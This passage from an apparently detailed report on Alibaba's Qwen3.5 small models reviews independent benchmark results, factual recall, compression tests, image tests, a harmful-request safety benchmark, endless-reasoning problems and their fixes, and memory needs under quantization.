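On March 5, three days after the release, Artificial Analysis published scores for all four small models on its Intelligence Index. The index combines a model's results on several benchmarks, including the telecom part of TAU2-Bench, into a single number. This makes models easy to rank but doesn't show where each is strong or weak, and a different choice of benchmarks could change the ranking.

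### Scores on the Intelligence Index

These scores are for thinking mode, in which all four models write unusually long responses. The table compares each model with an older Qwen model chosen by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Index score | Older Qwen model | Its score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | Qwen3-4B-2507 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16 | Qwen3-1.7B | 13 (estimated) | 3 |
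| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9 | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.5 | 2.5 |

In Artificial Analysis's comparison, the 9B had the highest score of any model under 10 billion parameters, and the 4B had the highest under 5 billion. Artificial Analysis wrote that the 9B scored roughly double the next closest models under 10 billion, naming Falcon-H1R-7B (16) and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 (15). Those were the closest models from other developers, but two older Qwen models scored 17 and 18, so the 9B scored a little less than double the previous generation. The 2B matched Falcon-H1R-7B's score with less than a third of its parameters.

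The 15-point gain for the 9B probably overstates the progress between generations, because its predecessor in the table, Qwen3-VL-8B, was a fairly weak baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B scored one point lower than Qwen3-4B-2507, a model half its size. The 9B still beats Qwen3-4B-2507 by 14 points. Alibaba's changes in this generation helped the 4B and 9B much more than the two smallest models, which gained 3 points or less.

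Unlike Alibaba's own tables, this comparison includes other companies' models of the 9B's size. It is good evidence that the 9B was the strongest small model of early March 2026 on this mix of tasks. It doesn't test the headline claim about gpt-oss-120B, because it ranks only models under 10B.

### Factual recall and the "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis also ran AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The questions are not multiple choice, and a model may decline to answer. The 9B answered 14.7 percent of the questions correctly and the 4B 12.8 percent.

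The firm also reported "hallucination rates" of 82 percent for the 9B and 80 percent for the 4B. It is easy to read this as the share of all answers that are false, but the rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The rate measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer correctly. A model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest has a rate of 100 percent, although only a tenth of its answers are wrong. The next table uses the rate and the accuracy to calculate how many answers would be wrong in 1,000 questions.

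| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 147 | about 700 | about 150 | −56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | about 700 | about 170 | −57 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 127 | about 730 | about 140 | −61 |

The published score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches the figures in the table to within rounding. A model that declined every question would score 0, and all three models score below that. When the 9B answers a question, it is right about one time in six.

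The new 4B recalls almost exactly as many of these facts as the old one. Artificial Analysis pointed out that its slightly better score comes from guessing less often. The 4B still gained 9 points on the Intelligence Index.

The same 9B still gets 81.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, where each question supplies four options and usually enough detail to work with. Random guessing would earn 25 percent. Suppose a question describes a chemical reaction and lists four possible products. A model that knows the general rules can reason through the steps and reject three of the products without having seen that reaction before. But it can't work out the year in which an obscure treaty was signed if it didn't store that fact in training. The 9B's size limits how many such facts it can store, as its SimpleVQA result also suggested.

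The 9B is therefore much safer for answering questions about a supplied document than for answering factual questions without one. A program that looks up facts and adds them to the prompt would avoid much of the problem, but the models' tendency to answer without the facts is still a risk whenever the lookup finds nothing.

### Predicting newly published text

None of these tests rules out that Alibaba's training data contained the questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how well base models predict newly published text, token by token. It has no questions or answer key, so memorizing all of GPQA would not improve a model's score.

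They express the result as compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because an ideal code spends few bits on tokens that the model expected and many on surprises. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The compression rate is the total cost as a percentage of the text's original size:

CR = 100 × (−Σ log₂ p(token)) / (8 × number of bytes)

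A lower rate is better. The 9B base model's overall rate is 6.59 percent, so it could in theory compress a 1,000-byte passage to about 66 bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models whose tokenizers split text differently.

The test set from July 2026 has 7,000 samples in 14 categories, including news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Tan and colleagues ran 80 base models on it and grouped them by size.

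| Base model | Compression rate | Place in its size group | Older Qwen base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.59 | 1st of 18 | Qwen3-8B, 6.80 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.98 | 1st of 20 | Qwen3-4B, 7.15 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.75 | 3rd of 23 | Qwen3-1.7B, 7.75 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.62 | 12th of 23 | Qwen3-0.6B, 8.72 |

The 0.8B and 2B are ranked in a group that includes all models below about 2 billion parameters. The 0.8B's twelfth place is better than it sounds, because all eleven models ahead of it have at least 1.2 billion parameters. It beats two slightly larger models, Google's Gemma 3 1B and MiniCPM5-1B. Two models with fewer parameters than the 2B rank above it. One of them, RWKV7-G1J-1.5B, has no attention layers and relies entirely on a fixed-size memory, as the DeltaNet layers do.

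The models therefore rank in broadly the same order here as on the benchmarks, at least for the larger two, but the margins are very different. The 9B scores nearly twice as high as its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, while here it improves on Qwen3-8B by 3 percent, which leaves it just short of Qwen3-14B, at 6.53. The 2B is level with Qwen3-1.7B to two decimal places, although it beat that model in 25 of 26 comparisons in Alibaba's tables.

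A modest improvement in the base models followed by a large one in post-training would produce this pattern. Contaminated benchmarks could also produce it, but that is a less ordinary explanation. Tan and colleagues tested the base models, while the benchmark scores come from post-trained models that reason at length before answering. Alibaba says most of its gains came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage this test measures. The result makes it unlikely that the small models owe their benchmark scores to far better pretraining.

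Across the 80 models, those that compressed technical text to a lower rate also tended to score higher on MMLU. The rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest rate gave the same order as ranking them from most to least accurate.

The 9B's rank varies widely by type of text. Among the 18 models near its size, it is first in eight of the ten categories of scientific papers and code and second in the other two, but thirteenth on news. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, predicts news, fiction and encyclopedia articles better. Alibaba evidently gave technical material a lot of weight in training, which suits a model for reasoning and coding but may be a drawback for someone who wants help with ordinary prose.

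The results are less favorable in other languages, although Alibaba advertises support for 201. On non-English encyclopedia articles, sampled evenly across languages, the 9B has a rate of 8.24, slightly worse than the 8.12 of its predecessor, Qwen3-8B. The new 4B and 2B also trail their Qwen3 counterparts. Covering more languages may reduce a small model's quality in each. This test doesn't measure how well the post-trained models converse in these languages.

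Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the text is new to every model, because an article may have circulated earlier in another form. The risk is lower for Qwen3.5 than for models released later, because Alibaba published its weights months before the July test.

### Questions about images

Artificial Analysis re-ran the visual test MMMU-Pro on the small models, which allows a direct check on Alibaba's scores.

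| Model | Alibaba | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.1 | 69.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.3 | 65.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 31.2 | 25.8 | −5.4 |

The scores for the 9B and 4B agree about as well as two separate runs can. Both models also remain far ahead of the older Qwen3-VL-8B (56.6) and of Ministral 3 8B (46.0), from the French company Mistral. The gap for the 0.8B is too large to be chance on a test with well over a thousand questions. A difference in the prompt, the length limit or the method of extracting answers probably explains it, and the smallest model seems the most sensitive to such details.

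A later academic test shows how much a length limit can affect scores. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) studied ways to combine the answers of several vision-language models, and first measured each model alone. They ran every model three times with the same prompts and used gpt-oss-120B to grade answers that simple text matching could not. The table below shows their results for the 9B and some rivals, with thinking off in every row except the second.

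| Model | MMMU | MathVista | OCRBench | WildVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 67.7 | 81.7 | 87.9 | 55.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.5 | 71.4 | 85.7 | 42.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.3 | 70.2 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 60.1 | 63.7 | 75.9 | 44.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 34.0 |

MathVista tests mathematics with figures, and OCRBench tests reading text in images. WildVision consists of open-ended questions, and its score is the share of responses that a judge preferred to a reference answer. With thinking off, the 9B clearly leads on every test except OCRBench, where the rival models GLM and MiniCPM score slightly higher.

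On MMMU, thinking lowered the 9B's score by almost 5 points, and its scores with and without thinking were both below the 78.4 that Alibaba reports. Smith and Ferrie stopped the 9B at 16,384 tokens, a fifth of what Qwen recommends for hard problems, so it may have lost points by running out of tokens before it answered, as the two smallest models did in the Sci-CoE experiments. The comparison with other thinking models is also uneven, because GLM-4.6V-Flash was allowed twice as many tokens. With thinking on, it scored 69.2 on MMMU and 83.2 on MathVista, ahead of the 9B in the same mode. Developers with a tight limit on response length would probably do better to turn the 9B's thinking off for this kind of question.

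In *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all four sizes on a task closer to everyday use. They showed 15 models photographs of plants, animals and landmarks and asked 19,452 multiple-choice questions, such as which family a plant belongs to or which country a windmill is in. The InternVL3.5 models, another open-weight family, came in similar sizes.

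| Qwen3.5 | Accuracy | InternVL3.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 68.1% | 1B | 65.9% |
| 2B | 74.2% | 2B | 72.9% |
| 4B | 83.8% | 4B | 82.3% |
| 9B | 86.8% | 8B | 84.2% |

With so many questions, the standard error of each score is only about 0.3 points, so Qwen's lead at every size is real, though small. The 9B practically matches the 38B InternVL model (87.0 percent). It leads InternVL3.5-8B by less than 3 points on this test, compared with 15 on MMMU. This suggests that the two families are close at recognizing what is in an image, and that most of the 9B's advantage on academic tests comes from reasoning about it.

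Shi and colleagues deliberately left out obscure facts, which helps explain why these accuracies are higher than the 14.7 percent on AA-Omniscience. From 205,194 candidates, they kept only the roughly one in ten that models from four families could all answer in a text-only check. They also gave four answer options for each question. The test therefore measures whether a model can connect a photograph to something it probably knows.

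The study's main purpose was to measure how stable models' answers are. Shi and colleagues repeated each question with different wording, with a nearer or more distant photograph, with the options in another order, or in another language. They then used the model's internals to estimate how much the change weakened its preference for its first answer. A score of 1 means the preference did not weaken, and 0.5 means the estimated loss was as large as the model's original margin over the closest threatened option.

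| Model | Average over all changes | Options in another order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.946 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.870 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.879 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.890 | 0.789 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.888 | 0.768 |

The 9B is the most consistent of the four, and the 4B, though far more accurate than the 2B and 0.8B, is the least consistent. In one example, the 4B placed a windmill in Canada and then, when given a photograph of it from farther away, in Norway. The measure also gives a model credit for repeating a wrong answer, so the 0.8B's respectable score doesn't mean it is reliable. With the 4B, it is useful to ask a multiple-choice question more than once with the options shuffled.

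### The 0.8B and 2B against older small models

On the Intelligence Index, the 0.8B beats its predecessor, Qwen3-0.6B, which is missing from Alibaba's tables, by 2.5 points. Results were much less favorable to the 0.8B in *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), in which the Chinese carmaker Xpeng ran 22 benchmarks on both models and on its own small model for robots and cars. In the table, the first number is for thinking off and the second for thinking on, except for Xpeng's model, which has no thinking mode.

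| Test | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3-0.6B | IronLLM-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 35.4 / 45.9 | 24.4 / 37.6 | 42.1 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 29.0 / 31.4 | 42.3 / 51.8 | 47.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 45.3 / 57.3 | 56.6 / 55.1 | 75.6 |
| RULER (long texts) | 87.5 / 82.1 | 40.4 / 60.0 | 87.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.4 / 31.1 | 61.8 / 78.3 | 78.6 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 43.8 / 17.0 | 52.2 / 74.8 | 67.4 |
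| HumanEval (short programs) | 15.2 / 29.3 | 32.9 / 52.4 | 46.3 |
| BFCL v3 (calling functions) | 38.8 / 39.0 | 47.9 / 49.3 | 49.4 |

With thinking on, the 0.8B scores lower than the older, smaller Qwen3-0.6B on 15 of the 22 tests, including every test of mathematics and code. It also does worse at mathematics with thinking on than with it off. The most likely reason is the severe repetition that Yang and colleagues at Xpeng noticed in its reasoning on such problems. They add that the makers of MiniCPM5 had reported similar results.

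Xpeng's scores for the 0.8B don look biased against it, although Xpeng has an interest in a rival scoring poorly. On MMLU-Pro, Xpeng gives the 0.8B higher scores than Alibaba does in both modes (Alibaba reports 29.7 and 42.3). On IFEval without thinking, it gives a lower score, 45.3 against 52.1. The Chinese exam result is suspicious, because 29 percent is barely above chance on questions with four options, and the 0.8B got 47.9 with thinking on CMMLU, a similar test. The grading software may have missed many of its answers.

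The comparison also helps separate the effects of the network's design from those of its training. Yang and colleagues at Xpeng gave IronLLM-0.6B the same number of layers of each type and the same hidden dimension as the 0.8B. Both score about 87 on RULER, more than twice as much as Qwen3-0.6B without thinking, so the mixed layout probably explains part of their ability to handle long texts. IronLLM does far better than the 0.8B in mathematics and code despite having fewer parameters, so the layout can't be what holds the 0.8B back there. Xpeng devoted more than a third of the data in its first round of post-training to mathematics, and Alibaba may have had other priorities for its smallest model.

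The 2B also scored lower than an older model in a test of short, structured tasks. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, gave nine models 1,085 multiple-choice questions based on tasks that a company might automate, such as sorting messages by urgency or finding all the email addresses in a passage. Models had to reply with only one letter. Qwen3.5-2B answered 64.98 percent correctly, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is two generations older, answered 67.10 percent correctly.

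The difference between the two models isn't statistically significant. Cersosimo used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The older model was right on 200 of these and the newer one on 177. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time (p = 0.257). The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because a script generated the questions from only 158 basic forms, and a model that fails on one form is likely to fail on its variants.

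The one-letter rule also prevented the 2B from using its main advantage, thinking, which raises its score on Alibaba's MMLU-Pro test by 11 points. Its responses averaged two tokens. The results therefore don't show that the small models failed to improve over two generations, but they give a developer who needs instant one-letter answers no reason to replace Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was also almost four times as fast (0.072 seconds per answer against 0.267). Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an older model for programming, beat both with 75.67 percent.

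### Harmful requests

Smith and Ferrie included one safety test, MM-SafetyBench, among their 20 datasets. It has 1,680 questions with images, designed to get a model to give harmful help, such as instructions for making a computer virus. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, labels each response safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of responses labeled safe, so higher is better.

| Model | Attacks that failed |
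|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 58.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 52.7% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 46.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.2% |

Of these models, only Google's older and smaller Gemma 3 4B resisted more attacks than the 9B, but the judge still rated about a third of the 9B's responses unsafe. Thinking mode made little difference. Part of Gemma's lead could come from its limited ability, because a response that misses the point of a harmful request also counts as safe. Gemma scored just 45.2 on MMMU in the same study.

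A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing everything, so the test doesn't measure whether the 9B refuses harmless requests. It also doesn't cover political censorship, a reasonable concern with a model from a Chinese company. The scores don't apply to modified versions of the 9B, because further training can weaken a model's refusals. A developer who uses someone else's version needs to test that version.

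## Reports of overlong and endless reasoning

Several outside testers found that in thinking mode, the smallest models used up all their tokens on reasoning and never answered. Users of the two larger models also complained of this. The reports mix two problems. A model may reason for longer than it needs to and then answer, or it may enter a thinking loop, repeating itself until it reaches the token limit.

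Reasoning ends only when the model produces a special closing marker. Moonglade's *Why Qwen3.5 Falls Into Infinite Thinking* explains that this marker is a vocabulary entry like any other. The model has some probability of producing it at each step, but nothing guarantees that it ever will. A phrase that has just appeared several times also becomes more likely to appear again.

### What users reported

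The best-known complaint is about long reasoning in response to greetings. AI Productivity's *Qwen3.5 4B Overthinks Simple Prompts, Frustrating Local AI Users* summarizes a Reddit thread about the 4B in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When users said hello, the model wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning before replying, 400 to 600 for a trivial request by the article's estimate.

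In *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a post on the forum for the serving program vLLM, a user reported asking the 4B where the 2020 World Series was played and getting no answer. The posted reasoning repeatedly proposes and rejects St. Petersburg, Houston and Seattle, and at one point includes the words "I am stuck in a loop". (The games were in Arlington, Texas.) The model probably never wrote an answer, since the user had set a limit of 3,000 tokens and the text breaks off in mid-thought. An automated reply instead blamed the software that separates reasoning from answers. The 4B also apparently never stored the fact it was asked for.

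The 9B has the problem too. On the discussion page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF*, a compressed version of the model, one user could not stop the loops with any sampling settings, while another said that Alibaba's recommended settings had helped. Larger models can also reason for too long. *Wrangling Qwen's Overthinking with Workflows* reports that the 122B, when asked for a simple translation, first produced more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

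These reports don't show how often the problem occurs. People post when something goes wrong, and nobody knows how many greetings the 4B answered promptly. The posters also used different programs and compressed versions of the models, either of which could cause or worsen a loop. Only one of 45 thread titles on Hugging Face's discussion page for the 9B in spring 2026 was about reducing thinking, but that doesn't show that the problem was rare.

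Developers who ran many prompts provide firmer evidence. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which used the 4B as a comparison model, describes endless reasoning on a "non-trivial fraction of prompts". Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, cites a figure from the company Liquid AI, which found loops in 22.9 percent of the 4B's completions under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely token. Alibaba's suggested settings all add randomness, so the rate in normal use may well be lower.

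### Alibaba's warning and the 0.8B's scores

Alibaba warns on the 0.8B model's Hugging Face card that, even with the recommended settings, this model is "more prone to entering thinking loops" than other Qwen3.5 models and may not stop properly. It advises developers to tune the settings for their own task and watch the output as it arrives, so they can interrupt a loop.

Alibaba's benchmark table shows the effect. With thinking on, the 0.8B model scores 11.9 on GPQA, below the 25 expected from random guessing among four options. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scores 44.0 with thinking and 52.1 without.

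A model cannot easily do that much worse than guessing by reasoning badly. It can by not answering. *What Broke & Why* describes the mechanism: the program cuts the model off at the token limit, the grader finds no final answer, and the attempt counts as wrong. The score is therefore

score = share of attempts finished × accuracy on finished attempts

If at least 25 percent of the 0.8B model's readable answers were correct, its score of 11.9 percent means that it gave a readable answer in at most 48 percent of its attempts (11.9 / 25). More than half of its attempts must then have scored zero because the model looped or the grader could not read its answer.

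In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) measured both factors on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With thinking on, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, 93.3 percent of the 0.8B model's answers reached the limit. Every answer that finished was correct, so the model scored 6.7 percent. Most of the unfinished answers were stuck in loops, since 89.7 percent of all answers ended in repeated text.

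Looping is more likely on harder problems. At a temperature of 1.0, 39 percent of answers to four easy problems reached the limit, compared with 80 percent on MATH-500. This may be why thinking sharply lowers the 0.8B's score on GPQA but raises it on the easier MMLU-Pro.

In the Sci-CoE experiments, the 0.8B model scored 35.35 percent on GPQA Diamond, three times Alibaba's figure, even though it often failed to finish within 32,768 tokens. Alibaba's model card gives no output limit for its result, and the two teams may have used different prompts and sampling settings. Neither score is a good measure of how much science the model knows.

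### Token counts

Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model generated in one run of its Intelligence Index, on which the 9B and 4B led their size classes.

| Model | Output tokens | Compared with the 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | about 390 million | 4.0 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 260 million | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3.5-4B | about 240 million | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | about 230 million | 2.3 times |
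| Qwen3.5-27B | 98 million | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 86 million | 0.9 times |

Of the frontier models that Artificial Analysis listed for comparison, only GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest reasoning setting came close, with 202 million.

These totals combine long but useful reasoning with loops, and a few loops can inflate them a great deal. If a normal answer takes 5,000 tokens and a loop runs to 80,000, one looping answer in twenty raises the average to 8,750. The 0.8B has the lowest total of the four small models despite Alibaba's warning, so the totals clearly don't rank the models by how much they loop. Its ordinary answers may be shorter, or it may give up early on tasks with many steps.

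It is unclear why the small models are worse at stopping. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* suggests that Alibaba may have given them too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, because the larger models stop much more reliably. That would fit with Alibaba having trained the small models mainly by distillation, but it is a guess, since Alibaba has not disclosed its training recipe.

### Which models think by default

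With Alibaba's files, only the 4B and 9B models think by default. A setting called enable_thinking controls this through the template that formats the conversation. When thinking is on, the template ends the prompt with the marker that opens the reasoning. When it is off, the template also adds the closing marker, so the reasoning block is empty and the model goes straight to its answer.

Local packages can change whether a model reasons by default. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models, turned thinking off by default for all four sizes. Its 9B therefore answers directly, while the 9B from Alibaba's own files reasons first, so two people discussing "the 9B" may be describing different modes. Turning thinking back on was awkward at first. Windows users on Unsloth's page needed different quotation marks in the command, and some users of the program LM Studio edited the template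 by hand.

AI Productivity suggests asking the model in the prompt not to think at length. The template setting is a safer choice, since Qwen3.5 has no official switch for thinking within the conversation.

### Turning thinking off

Turning thinking off is the simplest remedy, and for the 0.8B often the best. Syed found that the 0.8B solved 41.0 percent of MATH-500 with thinking off. With thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 15.4 percent, even though the grading evidently gave credit for correct answers inside unfinished reasoning, since only one or two of the 500 attempts finished their reasoning. In a throughput test by Kundu, none of 256 answers without thinking reached the limit, and the median length was 513 tokens.

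Whether thinking improves accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how multimodal models respond with and without thinking, thinking lowered the 0.8B's accuracy from 25.2 to 23.1 percent but raised the 4B's by 6.4 points. Even the 0.8B does better with thinking on some tests, such as the robotics reasoning test ERQA, where it scores 34.5 with thinking and 23.8 without.

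### Temperature and presence penalty

Users who want to keep thinking on can change how the program turns each token's score z into a probability:

p(token) ∝ exp((z − αc) / T)

T is the temperature, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. α is the presence penalty, and c is 1 if the token has already appeared in the answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model is about to write "Wait" again, with a score of 5, and the only alternative scores 3. The alternative has a 3 percent chance at a temperature of 0.6 and a 12 percent chance at 1.0. If the alternative has not appeared before, a presence penalty of 1.5 raises its chance at 1.0 to 38 percent. But the penalty does not grow with each repetition, and after thousands of tokens the alternative has probably appeared too. Both scores then drop by 1.5 and the chance returns to 12 percent, which may be why Kundu saw so many loops with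 the penalty set at 1.5.

Alibaba's recommendations on the 0.8B card are as follows.

| Mode and task | Temperature | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, text | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Thinking, images or precise coding | 0.6 | 0 |
| No thinking, text | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No thinking, images | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The second row looks risky for this model because it combines the lower temperature with no penalty. When Kundu raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and left the penalty at 1.5, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 7.8 to 19.6 percent, still less than half its score without thinking.

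According to the card, the presence penalty can be raised to 2, at the risk of mixed languages and slightly worse answers. The mixing probably occurs because a word in another language can carry the same meaning without the penalty. Some programs offer stronger penalties that increase with the length of the repeated passage. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that one of these, DRY, lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points in tests on other models. Working through algebra often involves writing the same expression more than once.

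LM Studio had no control for the presence penalty until a later test version, so its early users could not follow Alibaba's advice. One of them curbed the 9B model's reasoning with other settings and an instruction to be concise, but suspected that the result was worse than turning thinking off.

### Output limits and reasoning budgets

Alibaba recommends an output limit of 32,768 tokens for most questions and 81,920 for very hard problems. A higher limit helps a model that is still making progress, but it does little for one that is repeating itself and makes each failed answer take longer. An ordinary, lower limit can cut the model off before it answers, because the reasoning and the answer both count toward it.

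A reasoning budget avoids this by counting only the reasoning. When the budget runs out, the program inserts the closing marker, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. vLLM and llama.cpp both have this feature, although Moonglade lists several early bugs in llama.cpp's version. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes using a budget of about 32,000 tokens for the 4B, and calls the small thinking models hard to deploy without one.

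A much tighter reasoning budget can work on the 0.8B model. In *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026), a study of video question answering, 48 of 120 answers reached the 2,048-token limit before the reasoning ended. Ending the reasoning at 1,024 tokens gave better results than letting it run, while turning thinking off gave worse ones.

### Repairing the weights

In November 2026, several researchers tried to reduce the loops by changing the model itself. Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the 0.8B's weights without ordinary training. Kundu set out to replicate their study using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Claude's best edit changed 6,144 weights. It made "Wait" less likely and the closing marker more likely, and it scaled the model's final output, which has the same effect as raising the temperature.

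Syed applied ordinary training to the 0.8B, using correct answers the model had written with thinking off. Changing 140 weights raised the thinking-mode score at 4,096 tokens from 15.4 to 39.0 percent. Changing 1,398 weights gave a similar result with only fifty examples and two minutes on one graphics processor.

The table gives MATH-500 scores for the 0.8B with a limit of 32,768 tokens, except in the last row, which gives Syed's result without thinking.

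| Version | Correct | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking (Kundu) | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude's edit (Kundu) | 58.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit (Syed's test) | 52.1% | 32.0% |
| Trained edit, 1,398 weights (Syed) | 45.7% | 11.5% |
| Astra's edit plus a half-strength trained edit (Syed) | 62.2% | 8.2% |
| Original, no thinking (Syed) | 41.0% | – |

Compared with turning thinking off, the trained edit alone is only a little better, but the combined edit is 21 points better. The 0.8B model can therefore gain a lot from reasoning when it finishes.

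Part of Claude's success came from temperature alone. When Kundu kept only the output scaling, the MATH-500 score reached 20.9 percent, so most of the gain there came from the changes to particular tokens. But on IFEval, the scaling accounted for nearly all of the rise from 22.2 to 54.2. A stronger scaling, equivalent to a temperature of 1.0, gave 45.8, close to the 44.0 that Alibaba reports at that temperature. With this stronger scaling, only 28 percent of the MATH-500 answers still looped, but 77 percent reached the limit, many of them by rambling.

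The repairs don't help with every task. Syed's larger edit, of 139,750 weights, raised the score on school mathematics from 13.6 to 56.1 percent but did not help with code. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, the edited model scored 29.3 percent without thinking, compared with 34.1 percent for the original, a drop that could be due to chance. For images, *Keel* (2026) reports that edits to small Qwen3.5 models reduced looping and significantly raised accuracy.

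For the 4B, Syed cites a training method from Liquid AI that penalizes the first token of a loop. It cut the rate of loops under greedy decoding from 22.9 percent to 1 percent. Alibaba later added a setting for reasoning effort in Qwen3.8. It defaults to the highest level, which Willison found produced "spectacular over-thinking".

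## Measurements on phones and low-memory PCs

Overlong reasoning is a bigger nuisance on slow hardware, where people are most likely to run small models. A device's memory size determines which models it can load, and its memory speed largely determines how fast they generate text. With weights compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, a laptop with 16 GB can run the 9B, a laptop with 8 GB is better suited to the 4B, and a recent high-end phone runs the 2B comfortably. In published tests, compression to 8 bits barely reduced accuracy. Compression to 4 bits usually reduced it only slightly, but in one case it lowered the 9B's score in contest mathematics by a fifth.

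### How quantization works

Alibaba publishes the weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds each parameter so that it needs fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a typical 4-bit method stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7. It also stores a scale factor for each small group of parameters, which the program uses to convert the whole numbers back to approximate parameter values.

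Suppose a group contains the parameters 0.62, −0.35, 0.08 and −1.05. At 4 bits, the stored numbers go up to 7, so the scale factor is the largest absolute value divided by 7, or 1.05 / 7 = 0.15. Dividing each parameter by 0.15 and rounding gives the stored numbers. At 8 bits, the stored numbers go up to 127 and the scale factor is about 0.0083.

| Original | Stored at 4 bits | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 8 bits |
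|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.620 |
| −0.35 | −2 | −0.30 | −0.347 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.083 |
| −1.05 | −7 | −1.05 | −1.050 |

At 4 bits, the smallest parameter almost doubles. The model still works because each layer adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out. One unusually large parameter does more harm because it increases the rounding errors in the rest of its group. If the last number were −4.2, the scale factor would be 0.6, and the program would restore 0.08 as 0 and −0.35 as −0.6. Developers therefore keep the groups small, often 32 to 128 parameters, but each group needs its own scale factor. A 16-bit factor for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter.

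Better methods take the other parameters into account when rounding each one. GPTQ, for example, runs sample texts through the model and compensates for the rounding errors so far by adjusting the parameters it has not yet rounded. The choice of sample texts may matter for the 9B.

### Memory for each size

The table gives the approximate size of the weights alone.

| Model | 16 bits, as published | About 4 bits |
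|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.6 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.6 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 GB | 3 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.3 GB | 6 GB |

At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the 19.3 GB of weights would shrink to 4.8 GB, but a "4-bit" file usually averages closer to 5 bits because it also stores scale factors, and Unsloth keeps the layers it considers important at 8 or 16 bits. Unsloth's guide lists the total memory needed for the 9B as 5.5 GB with 3-bit weights, 6.5 GB with 4-bit, 9 GB with 6-bit and 13 GB with 8-bit.

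Some 4-bit versions are much larger. RedHatAI's *Qwen3.5-9B-quantized.w4a16* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, takes up 11 GB. The "w4a16" in its name means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the intermediate results of the calculation). Red Hat compressed only the feed-forward networks and the full-attention layers, leaving the DeltaNet layers, the vocabulary tables and the vision encoder at 16 bits. The dimensions in Alibaba's configuration file show how much space each part takes.

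| Part of the 9B | Parameters | At 16 bits | In Red Hat's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks | 4.8 billion | 9.7 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Full-attention layers | 0.5 billion | 0.9 GB | 0.2 GB |
| DeltaNet layers | 1.6 billion | 3.2 GB | 3.2 GB |
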